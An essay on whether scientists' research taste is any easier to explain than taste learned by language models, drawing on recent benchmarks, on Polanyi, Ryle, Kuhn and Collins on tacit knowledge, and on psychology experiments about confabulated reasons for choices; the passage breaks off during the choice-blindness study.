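# Whether human scientists' research taste is any more explicable than learned taste

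## Research taste, how machines learn it, and four tests of explanation

Research taste is the judgment of which research problems and approaches are worth pursuing, made before anyone knows the results. Scientists use it when they choose a thesis topic, drop a line of experiments or vote on a grant. The term is informal, and writers define it differently. *Research Taste Exercises*, by the AI researcher Chris Olah (writing as colah, 2021), limits it to roughly the ability to choose good problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds the choice of what to read and which methods to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes designing experiments and interpreting their results, though interpretation comes after the results and so counts as taste only to the extent that it determines what to try next.

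Brain Pickings' *On Scientific Taste* (2012) reproduces an older description of taste as a feeling. In this description, a person with taste feels that a line of work is worth following, "perhaps without knowing why", and only the results can show how far to trust the feeling.

Suppose a microbiologist must recommend one of two proposals for a small grant. Both concern persister cells, bacteria that survive a dose of antibiotic that kills their genetically identical neighbours. The imaging proposal is to build a new device to film single cells as they go dormant. The relapse proposal is to use standard laboratory methods to test whether patients whose infections return carry more persisters than patients who recover. She recommends the relapse proposal. When a colleague asks why, she says the result would change how doctors treat the infection, and nobody knows the result yet.

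Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, built 80 questions from 19 machine learning papers. Each question gives a research goal, the results so far and two possible next steps, one that the paper's authors recommended and one from a similar paper. Ten people answered a subset of the questions, and 61% of their 95 definite choices matched the recommendation of the paper's authors. Trehan and Chopra do not treat that recommendation as the correct answer.

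How well machines do depends on which part of taste one measures. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human experts the same research problems and compared how much computing time their experiments needed to reach the same score. The best model needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempt, on tasks designed to give quick feedback. Models do worse at choosing between written proposals, where they get no such feedback. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found that the best model matched the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

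### Language models and their training signals

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It stores what it learns in billions of numbers, called parameters, which are not set by hand and have no labels. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training that adjusts the parameters using examples of one task. The trainer can show the model questions with the desired answers, or let it answer and reward the answers that prove right. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It reads like reasoning, and the answer may well depend on it, but training that rewards only the final answer does not check the steps.

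To fine-tune a model on taste, a developer needs a signal, something in the data that marks one choice as better than another. The most direct signal is which proposal experienced scientists preferred. A model trained to give the same answer is imitation-trained. In the microbiologist's case, the record would read "relapse proposal". Such records are scarce because published papers mostly leave the choices out. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, instead used Git histories, the logs that programmers keep of each change to their code. They reconstructed 13,271 research decisions from 599 projects. The researchers on those projects later abandoned about 12% of the decisions and replaced another 12%. The logs show what the researchers did, but an outsider mostly has to infer why.

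Another signal is reception, meaning other scientists' verdicts on the work, such as citations or the rank of the journal that published it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's impact as the sum of its expected citations over all the years after publication. They pair papers from the same field and year and label the more cited one as better. The models in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) learned from journal rank. For the microbiologist's two proposals, a reception signal would be the citation counts of the resulting papers some years later. Drawing on earlier studies of how science works, Trehan and Chopra argue that citations and journal decisions reflect the visibility of authors and the prestige of venues more than the quality of research, and that they arrive years late.

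The remaining signal is the result itself, which becomes the label once somebody runs the experiment. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and labelled as the winner the method that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). The model in *MLE-World* (2026) likewise learned from records of what happened when machine learning programs ran. For the relapse proposal, the label would record whether the relapsing patients did carry more persisters. Nobody's opinion enters such a label directly, although people's opinions had already determined which methods were tried and which comparisons were published.

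A model that learns from citations or experimental results is outcome-trained, since both record what happened to the research afterwards. They differ for the purpose of explanation because each person who cited a paper had some reason to, even if none of them could explain the total count, whereas a measured result need not have any human reason behind it.

### The claim about copied taste

The view that copying gives the more explicable judge resembles one side of a wider debate about how to train AI systems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* distinguishes outcome supervision, which gives a model feedback on its final result, from process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of its chain of thought. OpenAI expects process supervision to yield more interpretable reasoning and calls outcome supervision generally harder to scrutinise. Ought's *The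 spectrum* (2022) makes a similar distinction with the example of a business adviser. One version imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, and another optimises for actions that look good once the returns are known. Ought prefers to supervise the process.

Applied to research taste, the claim is that taste learned by imitation is legible because humans can give reasons for the choices it copies, whereas taste trained on outcomes may not rest on any reason a human would recognise.

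The case for process supervision does not carry over easily to this claim. Process supervision checks the steps, but a model that learns only which proposal the microbiologist picked gets feedback on the final answer alone, as in outcome supervision. Baig and colleagues, for instance, collected written comments from their researchers along with the scores, but the labels in their benchmark come from the scores. Any legibility an imitation-trained model has therefore depends on the reasons the microbiologist gives being her real ones, and on the model having learned to choose as she does for the same reasons.

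### Four tests of explanation

Whether a judgment is explicable depends on what the explanation is for. Four tests cover most of what people want from an explanation, and each applies to any judge, human or machine.

The report test is whether the reasons a judge states match the factors that drove the choices. The microbiologist passes if the benefit to patients that she cites drives her choices from one grant round to the next. Her answer to her colleague is a post-hoc account, an explanation put together afterward, and such accounts can be true. She fails if something else drove her choices, such as a dislike of engineering projects that she has never noticed in herself. If she is sincere, her answer is then a confabulation, a sincere explanation that does not describe what caused the choice. The same test applies to a model. In both cases, a stated reason can match without self-knowledge,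 because most people would guess that a reviewer cares about importance, and a model trained on a lot of text about reviewing can produce the same guess. A match counts as self-knowledge only if the judge's report is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has never seen the judge choose.

A judge passes the prediction test if hearing her explanation helps someone else predict her next choices. The colleague who has heard the microbiologist's reasons predicts her next ten recommendations, and so does another colleague with the same training who hasn't heard them. She passes if the first colleague does better. An accurate explanation such as "I go for what matters to patients" may still fail, because the listener cannot tell which projects she will think matter to patients. A model is tested the same way, with a person as the listener. An explanation can pass this test and fail the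 report test, since a false account of the cause may still correlate with the choices well enough to predict them.

An explanation passes the teaching test if a novice who is given it comes to choose as the judge does. This requires more than predicting the judge's choices, because the novice must apply the reasons to new problems as her own. She must also learn to do this from the explanation itself. If a doctoral student comes to share the microbiologist's taste after five years in her laboratory, that shows taste can pass from one person to another, but not that words can convey it. Similarly, if a second model is trained on thousands of the first model's choices and ends up agreeing with it, the training has copied the choices without explaining them.

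Gong and colleagues ran an experiment close to a teaching test. They had one model read the decision histories of 19 projects and write out general patterns, for example that a researcher facing several tangled causes should build a small problem that isolates them. They then gave these patterns to a second model and asked it for the next decision in 134 other projects. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how closely it matched what the researchers did next, and the patterns raised the average from about 1.33 to 1.62. Some of those researchers' taste can evidently be put into words. But a model wrote the patterns after studying the record, and the researchers may or may not have been able to state them.

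In the correction test, someone refutes a stated reason for a choice to see whether this affects the choice. The microbiologist said that nobody yet knows whether persisters cause relapse. Suppose her colleague hands her a large published study that settled the matter. She passes if her support for the relapse proposal weakens, even if it does not collapse, since she had another reason as well. She fails if she accepts the study, finds a new reason and rates the proposal exactly as before. She also fails if she gives way to every objection, sound or unsound, so the colleague should try a bad one too. An experimenter can go further with a model than with a person, by giving it the same pair again in a new session, with that one fact altered and no memory of its earlier answer.

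All of this assumes that a choice is stable enough to explain. Trehan and Chopra showed each pair of proposals to eight models twice, reversing the order the second time, and the models changed their choice in 12.5% to 28.7% of pairs, depending on the model. No reason based on the proposals could explain these changes. The human participants saw each pair in only one order, so the experiment gives no comparable figure for people.

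### Fitted weights

The report test needs evidence of what drove a judge's choices that is independent of the judge's own account. This evidence is usually a set of fitted weights, which are statistical estimates, based on the choices themselves, of how important each factor was.

Suppose each proposal has a score from 0 to 10 for novelty, importance and feasibility. The microbiologist, reviewing for the fund, claims to give these factors weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A statistician takes a hundred of her past choices between pairs of proposals and computes the difference between the two proposals' scores on each factor. Logistic regression then finds the weights that make her choices most probable, assuming that the larger a proposal's lead in weighted score, the more likely she is to choose it. Only the weights' proportions matter, so the statistician scales them to add up to 1, which gives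 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

Now take the two persister proposals.

| | Novelty | Importance | Feasibility | Total by claimed weights | Total by fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging proposal | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3.6 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 6.4 | 0.9 + 2.8 + 1.2 = 4.9 |
| Relapse proposal | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1.2 + 3.2 + 1.2 = 5.6 | 0.3 + 5.6 + 1.2 = 7.1 |

The weights she claims to use predicted that she would recommend the imaging proposal, but she recommended the relapse proposal, as the weights that fit her record predicted.

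When two proposals are equally feasible, the two sets of weights disagree only if one proposal leads on novelty, the other leads on importance, and the novelty lead is between one and seven times the importance lead. If the leads on the three factors vary independently, with the same bell-shaped spread, pairs like this one, on which the two sets disagree, make up roughly one in five. That share is the angle between the two sets, taken as directions in space, divided by 180 degrees, and here the angle is about 35 degrees. The microbiologist could find that her stated policy agrees with some 80% of her past decisions and reasonably conclude that she follows it.

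Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned models on the choices of 100 invented characters, each of whom picked between things such as flats or refrigerators according to random weights on five attributes. They then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights the models had learned, and compared these with the weights the models reported in separate sessions, where the earlier choices were not visible. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them by common sense.

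Fitted weights describe a pattern in the choices, but different processes in a person or a machine can produce the same pattern. If the microbiologist really favours projects run by hospitals, and those projects tend to score high on importance, the regression will attribute the effect of hospital involvement to importance. The scores themselves can also be biased. A reviewer who already likes a proposal may overrate its importance, so it is safer to have somebody else do the scoring.

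### A difference in kind or in degree

Human and outcome-trained judgment differ in kind on a given test if one judge can pass it and the other could not, even in principle. They differ in degree if both pass in part. Suppose a listener correctly forecasts 55% of the microbiologist's choices unaided and 70% after hearing her reasons, while the same figures for an outcome-trained model are 55% and 60%. The reasons help in both cases, so the difference, though large, is one of degree.

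A difference in kind would require something stronger, for instance that an outcome-trained model chooses by a pattern spread over thousands of small features of a proposal, with no description shorter than the pattern itself. No explanation a person could take in would then help them forecast its choices. But the microbiologist's feeling for a good project may be no different. Philosophers since Michael Polanyi have called some of what experts know tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that guides what a person does but that the person does not, or cannot, put into words. If experts could put their taste into words but do not, better questions might bring it out, and they would pass the tests in part. If they cannot, they may fail in principle some of the tests that outcome-trained models are supposed to fail, and the difference in kind would no longer separate people from machines.

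A single clear pass by an outcome-trained model would refute the claim that such models could never pass that test, even in principle. A long run of failures would show only that the explanations tried so far did not work on the listeners who heard them, so establishing the claim would take an argument as well as data.

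## Philosophical arguments that experts know more than they can say

One well-known argument holds that experts cannot put all of their judgment into words. It comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy because he thought philosophers had misdescribed what scientists do. His book *The Tacit Dimension* begins with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". According to *Tacit knowledge* (2020), this remark suggests defining tacit knowledge only negatively, as knowledge that cannot be told, so its meaning depends on what counts as telling. Several objections to Polanyi depend on how "tell" is understood.

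### Attending from clues to a whole

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, models expert judgment on visual perception. When someone moves a hand in front of their face, its apparent size, shape and colour should keep changing, yet they see the hand as unchanged. They rely on clues that they do not attend to, such as the contraction of their eye muscles and the objects at the edge of their view. If they watch their finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, which hides the surroundings, the finger seems to swell as it comes nearer.

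Polanyi describes tacit knowing as attending from clues to the whole that they make up. He calls our awareness of the clues subsidiary and our awareness of the whole focal. People recognise a face among thousands in this way and usually cannot say how. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Polanyi thinks that scientific discovery differs from perception only in range and degree, and that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for an inquiry.

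Suppose the microbiologist judges the relapse proposal this way. Her clues might include the number of patients, the applicants' earlier papers and a remark a clinician made to her years ago. She relies on these clues while attending to the project's promise, so when her colleague asks for her reasons, she describes the promise. Her answer is sincere but leaves out most of what led to her judgment.

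Polanyi also argues that people lose their grasp of the whole when they focus on the clues. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself, and Polanyi holds that anyone who focuses wholly on one clue destroys its meaning. At most this shows that the microbiologist cannot examine her clues while she is relying on them, but she could examine them the next day. Polanyi allows that people can observe some clues directly, such as objects at the edge of their view, but says they never experience others at all, such as the stirrings of the inner ear.

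Polanyi cites a 1949 study as experimental evidence that people can know more than they can tell. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result in 1956 but accepted it in 1960. Yet Lazarus and McCleary could have listed the syllables, and anyone with the list could have predicted when a participant would expect a shock. Somebody else may be able to describe what a person cannot say about herself, and fitted weights serve this purpose. The philosopher John Preston (2022) makes a broader criticism, concluding that Polanyi stretched the results of Gestalt psychology, the school that studied how people perceive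 wholes, further than they go.

### Choosing problems and judging merit

In a passage of *The Tacit Dimension* that *more Meno* reproduces, Polanyi asks how anyone can see a problem at all, let alone a good and original one. He answers that seeing a problem means sensing that facts nobody has yet connected belong together. The problem is good if the facts do belong together, and original if nobody else has sensed that they do.

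Polanyi uses tacit knowing to solve a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*: someone who knows what he is looking for has no problem to solve, and someone who does not know cannot expect to find it. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* argues that one can easily escape the puzzle without tacit knowing. For example, a person can know what conditions a solution must meet without knowing the solution. The microbiologist knows exactly what would settle whether relapsing patients carry more persisters. But she can know that without knowing whether the answer is worth having, which is what research taste concerns.

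Polanyi did not regard that judgment as wholly mysterious. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, says that a scientist should choose a problem neither too hard nor too easy for her, which will be the one that excites her most. He also lists the criteria by which scientists judge merit:

- plausibility, in the light of what scientists currently believe;
- scientific value, which combines accuracy, systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of the subject;
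- originality, which he measures by how much a discovery would surprise other scientists.

These criteria trade off against one another. Physics makes up for a dull subject matter with accuracy and theoretical scope, while biology makes up for less accuracy and scope with a more interesting subject matter. The discovery of Neptune was daring but had no great systematic importance. Plausibility and scientific value encourage conformity, whereas originality encourages dissent, and Polanyi thinks science needs this tension.

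So scientists can name the criteria they use, but how they apply them is harder to explain, as one of Polanyi's own examples shows. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it energies of up to a hundred electron volts. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. When Polanyi asked physicists about it, they shrugged. They could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi thought they lost nothing by ignoring it. A physicist who called the result implausible would have given his true reason, but he would still have failed the prediction test with any listener who lacked a physicist's sense of what is plausible.

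Polanyi also took part in an attempt to write such judgments down. In 1945 Britain's University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to help balance research across the universities, and the society asked its committees to list neglected subjects that deserved preference. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. One recommendation was for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody brought it to his notice at Manchester, though he was professor of physical chemistry there. The episode is weak evidence that experts cannot state their priorities, because Polanyi had thought the exercise pointless from the start, and a committee may write vaguely to keep its members in agreement.

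Polanyi argues that scientists come to share standards through apprenticeship. *Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper from the London School of Economics, collects the main passages from his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958). By watching and imitating, the apprentice picks up the rules of an art, including "those which are not explicitly known to the master himself". Polanyi concludes that an art nobody practises for a generation disappears. He says connoisseurs such as wine tasters and diagnosticians learn in much the same way, and in *The Republic of Science* he extends the claim to the standards of scientific merit. If he is right, a model trained on the microbiologist's choices could also pick up rules that she does not know she follows, and asking her would not reveal them.

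### The regress of rules

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the most general argument that some knowledge must remain unstated, one that does not depend on perception, in "Knowing How and Knowing That" (1945). Ryle opposed the view that to act intelligently is to consult a rule and then act on it. People can consult and apply a rule well or badly, so on this view they would need a further rule for doing that well, and so on without end.

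1. To apply a rule to a case, a judge must decide how the rule bears on that case.
2. If she decides this by means of another rule, she must apply that rule too.
3. Nobody can apply infinitely many rules.
4. Therefore anyone who applies a rule at all applies at least one rule without the help of another.

Ryle imagines a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule, tactic and trick he can think of. The poor player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but may still play badly. If he does, the good player's explanation has failed the teaching test.

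Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a similar point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a pupil who has learned to add two. After 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists he is going on in the same way. The pupil can interpret any formula the teacher offers so that it fits what he wrote. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do. Polanyi makes the point with someone who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart, but he goes further and says that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge.

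The microbiologist's rule is "support work that will change how doctors treat patients". When her colleague asks what counts as a change in treatment, she says the result would have to alter a prescribing guideline. He then asks which results alter guidelines. However many of these questions she answers, she must at some point simply see that a proposal meets the description.

The regress argument proves that no set of rules applies itself, and that any explanation needs a listener with some competence of his own. But the regress applies to adding two as much as to choosing a grant proposal, and people explain addition to children every day, so it cannot be what makes taste harder to explain than arithmetic. An explanation works when it reaches judgments that the listener already makes as the speaker does. Almost everybody shares the judgments on which addition rests, but perhaps only a few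 specialists agree on which results would change a guideline, and this is why taste is harder to explain.

The regress also does not establish that part of an expert's judgment is beyond words. It shows that every explanation leaves some step unexplained, but it does not follow that there is a step no explanation can cover. When the colleague asked about treatment, the microbiologist added a rule about guidelines, which covered the step she had left open. The new rule left another step unexplained, but the two of them may agree on that one.

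### Kuhn on shared values

In his 1977 essay "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice", the historian of science Thomas Kuhn named five features that scientists want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning that the theory leads to new findings. He argued that scientists share these aims but cannot use them to settle a choice between rival theories, because each aim is imprecise and they often conflict.

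Kuhn's main example is the sun-centred astronomy of Copernicus. It was no more accurate than the older earth-centred system until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It was simpler in that it needed fewer circles to explain the rough motions of the planets, but it made computing a planet's position no easier. It also clashed with the physics of its day. Two astronomers who both valued simplicity and consistency could therefore reasonably disagree about it. Kuhn concluded that the five features function as values that influence a choice rather than rules that determine it. He attributed the differences in how scientists use them partly to their careers and personalities. He also thought such disagreement was useful, because some people need to work on a new theory before there is enough evidence to persuade everyone.

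Kuhn was writing about theories that scientists had already proposed, and research taste operates earlier. Still, his two difficulties have different consequences for explaining it. If scientists differed only in how they weigh shared values, taste would be easy to describe, because fitted weights would capture each person's policy in a few numbers. Imprecision in the values makes taste harder to explain. Suppose a reviewer does use the weights that the microbiologist claimed, and so prefers the imaging proposal by 6.4 to 5.6. If he instead scores the relapse proposal 6 for novelty rather than 3, because he counts testing an untested clinical claim as novel, its total rises by 1.2 to 6.8, since novelty is weighted at 0.4. He now prefers it, although his weights have not changed. To explain that choice he must explain why he gave a 6, and the regress begins again.

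Critics accused Kuhn of reducing theory choice to a matter of taste. He replied by comparing two remarks a friend might make on leaving a cinema. If the friend says he liked the film, nobody can tell him he is mistaken, but if he says it was hackneyed, others can dispute that and he owes them reasons. Kuhn thought scientists' choices were like the second remark. Research taste is also like this, despite its name, so it is fair to put scientists to the correction test. Experiments are needed to find out whether their choices actually change when a reason is shown to be wrong.

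### Collins's three types and the laser that nobody could build from a paper

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the British sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three types of tacit knowledge by why each goes unstated.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because of how they relate to one another. They may be keeping it secret, they may assume the listener already knows it, or nobody may have realised that it matters.

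Somatic tacit knowledge stays tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. The standard example is riding a bicycle, which riders know how to do tacitly even though a textbook can explain it. Polanyi gives the formula: to correct an imbalance, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed and inversely proportional to the angle of imbalance. A learner can't calculate and steer quickly enough to use this formula, but an engineer could use it to build a machine that balances.

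Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it only by living among its members. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, which depends on conventions about who gives way to whom. These conventions differ between cities and change over time, and Collins argues that nobody knows how to write them down. Whether such knowledge separates people from machines is also disputed.

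Collins came to the subject by studying lasers in the early 1970s. The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure") is a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. After a Canadian defence laboratory announced one in 1970, several British laboratories tried to build their own, and Collins interviewed the scientists involved. No laboratory succeeded using only written sources, or with help from a go-between who had not built a working laser. Those that succeeded had usually been in contact with people who had one, though some that had such contact still failed.

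Some of the missing knowledge was relational, in that scientists in competing laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not volunteer what the visitors had not thought to ask. Other knowledge was missing because nobody had yet put it into words. The electrical lead between two components had to be short, and builders who copied the layout of a working laser got this right without knowing that it mattered. Physicists later understood why, and after that anyone could state the requirement.

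Polanyi wrote that the methods of scientific inquiry cannot be explicitly formulated, and that only apprenticeship can therefore pass them on. The laser case shows that people can also learn by apprenticeship something that could be formulated. What builders needed to know about the lead had passed from one laboratory to another by imitation, yet it turned out to fit in a short sentence. Likewise, the fact that scientists learn research taste by apprenticeship doesn't show that nobody could formulate it, though what a scientist lacks may be harder to identify. A laser either works or doesn't, so its builders found out quickly that they lacked something and could look for it. A scientist with poor taste may wait years for a comparable sign.

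### Whether research taste is unspoken or unsayable

The microbiologist's taste probably includes all three types. Some of it is relational. She has heard that a similar imaging device failed elsewhere, and does not mention it because she assumes her colleague has heard too. Some resembles somatic knowledge. Years of reading proposals may have taught her to respond to more features at once than she could list or anyone could consciously add up. A statistician might still estimate the effects of those features. The resulting table would be as accurate as the formula for balancing a bicycle, but it would help a novice about as little.

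The rest is collective. Polanyi measures originality by how much a result surprises other scientists, so the microbiologist must know what her field expects to judge it. He adds that no scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science, but each can judge the areas next to her own. These areas overlap to form a network, and scientific opinion is held across that network rather than by any one scientist. The microbiologist may therefore be unable to explain fully why a result would matter, because part of the answer is spread among people she has never met, and that part will have changed in a few years.

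These cases look alike from outside because she gives a thin answer in each. The only way to tell them apart is to try to get a better answer, as psychologists have done with experts in other fields. A thin answer therefore doesn't show that nobody could improve on it, though Polanyi sometimes reasons as if it did. LSE distinguishes two readings of his claim that the rules of a skill are "unspecifiable". The weak reading is that a person need not specify the rules in order to use them, and the strong reading is that nobody could specify them. LSE argues that he uses the strong reading to impress and falls back on the weak one. His own words favour the weak reading, since he says that connoisseurship persists in science only where people have been unable to replace it with a measurable grading.

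In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor made an objection that the LSE paper also sets out. A person can know how to do something without being able to answer the question "How does one do it?", but Fodor insisted that the question must have an answer and that psychologists should find it. If a machine could simulate what the person does, he argued, its program would supply the answer, because one can always translate a program into English sentences. The LSE paper replies that similar behaviour may have different causes, just as a mechanical watch and a quartz watch tell the time by different mechanisms. Also, if a language model reproduced the microbiologist's choices, its program would be fully written down, but sentences listing its parameters would explain nothing to her colleague. Her taste could therefore be statable in Fodor's sense and still fail the prediction and teaching tests with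 every human listener.

The regress does rule out an explanation that would give her taste to someone with no relevant training. It leaves room for one that helps another microbiologist predict her choices. It applies equally to any rules extracted from an outcome-trained model, so it cannot by itself show that human and learned taste differ in kind. The stronger claim, that part of human taste is impossible for anyone to state, has its best support in Collins's collective tacit knowledge. But his case rests largely on the fact that nobody has found a way to write such knowledge down or to acquire it without joining the community. He is again inferring that people cannot articulate something from the fact that they have not.

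## Experiments on whether people know why they chose

Polanyi wrote about experts who can say too little about their judgment. Most people, however, readily explain their choices, and psychologists have spent half a century testing whether the explanations are true. They have studied choices of stockings, faces, jam and homes far more than choices of research, but the same question underlies the report test. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) gave the best-known negative answer to it. The paper quotes Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell and adds a converse, that "we sometimes tell more than we can know".

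### Stockings, cords and a pill

Nisbett and Wilson's usual method was to change one feature of a situation, measure whether the change affected what people did, and then ask them whether it had. In one study they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The passers-by chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

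Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some participants had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had shown to be no help. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord had not. So even the people who correctly credited the swinging cord may only have picked a likely-looking cause.

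In another experiment, in 1966, Nisbett and a colleague gave people a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling, which are also symptoms of being shocked. These people tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame their symptoms only on the shocks. Asked why, one typical participant suggested he had got used to shocks while building radios as a boy. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the experimenter explained the theory, the others tended to find it interesting and to think that many people probably reasoned that way, though they had not.

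People also report being influenced by things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary, and for some of them a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on the students' ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

### The observer's guess

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people arrive at such answers by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with others in their culture, rather than by remembering how they decided. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

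If this is right, a stranger given only a description of the situation should explain the choice as well as the person who made it can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Each reader rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the file guessed the effects from one-line summaries of the facts.

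For intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the effects that the experimenters measured, and the observers' had 0.98. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one is no guide to the other. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers were about as inaccurate. Readers and observers agreed closely even where both were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers had been right about intelligence only because everyone knows what is supposed to indicate it. They therefore proposed that a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's, which is the standard the report test also uses.

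Evidence from professionals was harder for Nisbett and Wilson to explain. Other researchers had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to each factor, and had compared the answers with weights fitted to their diagnoses or their assessments of shares. The two sets of weights differed considerably, but nearly every study found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson replied that these professionals had learned in training which factors ought to count, and could have recited the weights before seeing any cases. They argued that a test of whether a stockbroker has knowledge specific to himself should check whether the weights he reports for himself predict his decisions better than the weights he would attribute to another stockbroker. The same control would suit studies of grant reviewers, who have all learned that novelty and feasibility matter.

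### Objections to the 1977 argument

Nisbett and Wilson conceded several weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In some experiments the stated reason may have been the main one. Students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. A student who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it may have named the main reason, with the word pair only adding to it.

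Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of their studies used unsuitable statistical tests. One reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found evidence that readers did have some access to their reasons. The experiment also makes it hard to detect what any one reader knows, because each reader saw only one version of the file and the effect of the spilled coffee was measured as a difference between group averages. If one reader liked the applicant more for her clumsiness and said so, the averages would not show that this reader was right. According to Wikipedia's *Introspection illusion*, Wilson acknowledged in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

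Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted that many reports are wrong and tried to predict which. They argued that people can reliably report what they were attending to at the time, because it was in short-term memory, which holds the few things a person currently has in mind. When asked about something they never attended to, people have to infer the answer. For example, a shopper who never thought about where the stockings lay would have no memory of it.

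The timing of the question matters too. People who think aloud while they work report what they are attending to at that moment. After a long series of similar tasks, they remember little about any one of them, and may have worked so automatically that there was little to notice. If they are then asked a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?", they are likely to piece together an answer from whatever they recall, though Ericsson and Simon allow that a person who used the same procedure throughout may know it and simply report it. The detail in an answer also helps distinguish memory from guessing. Someone who merely agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals could be guessing, but if she names particular goals that fit other evidence of how she solved it, she probably remembers them.

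On this theory, the microbiologist's colleague would learn more by having her think aloud as she reads the two proposals than by asking about her taste afterwards. He would still miss the clues she relies on without attending to them, and Polanyi thought much of expert judgment rests on such clues.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Nisbett and Wilson mostly demonstrated errors by comparing groups, so it was unclear which individuals were mistaken. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced a way to identify individual errors. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card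 trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. The total was at most 26% when including swaps that people claimed afterwards to have noticed. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Three raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped compared the reasons for swapped and unswapped choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. For example, one who had chosen a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. These are clear confabulations, since the feature could not have caused the choice. Others cited a feature of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they still had some memory of the real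 choice.

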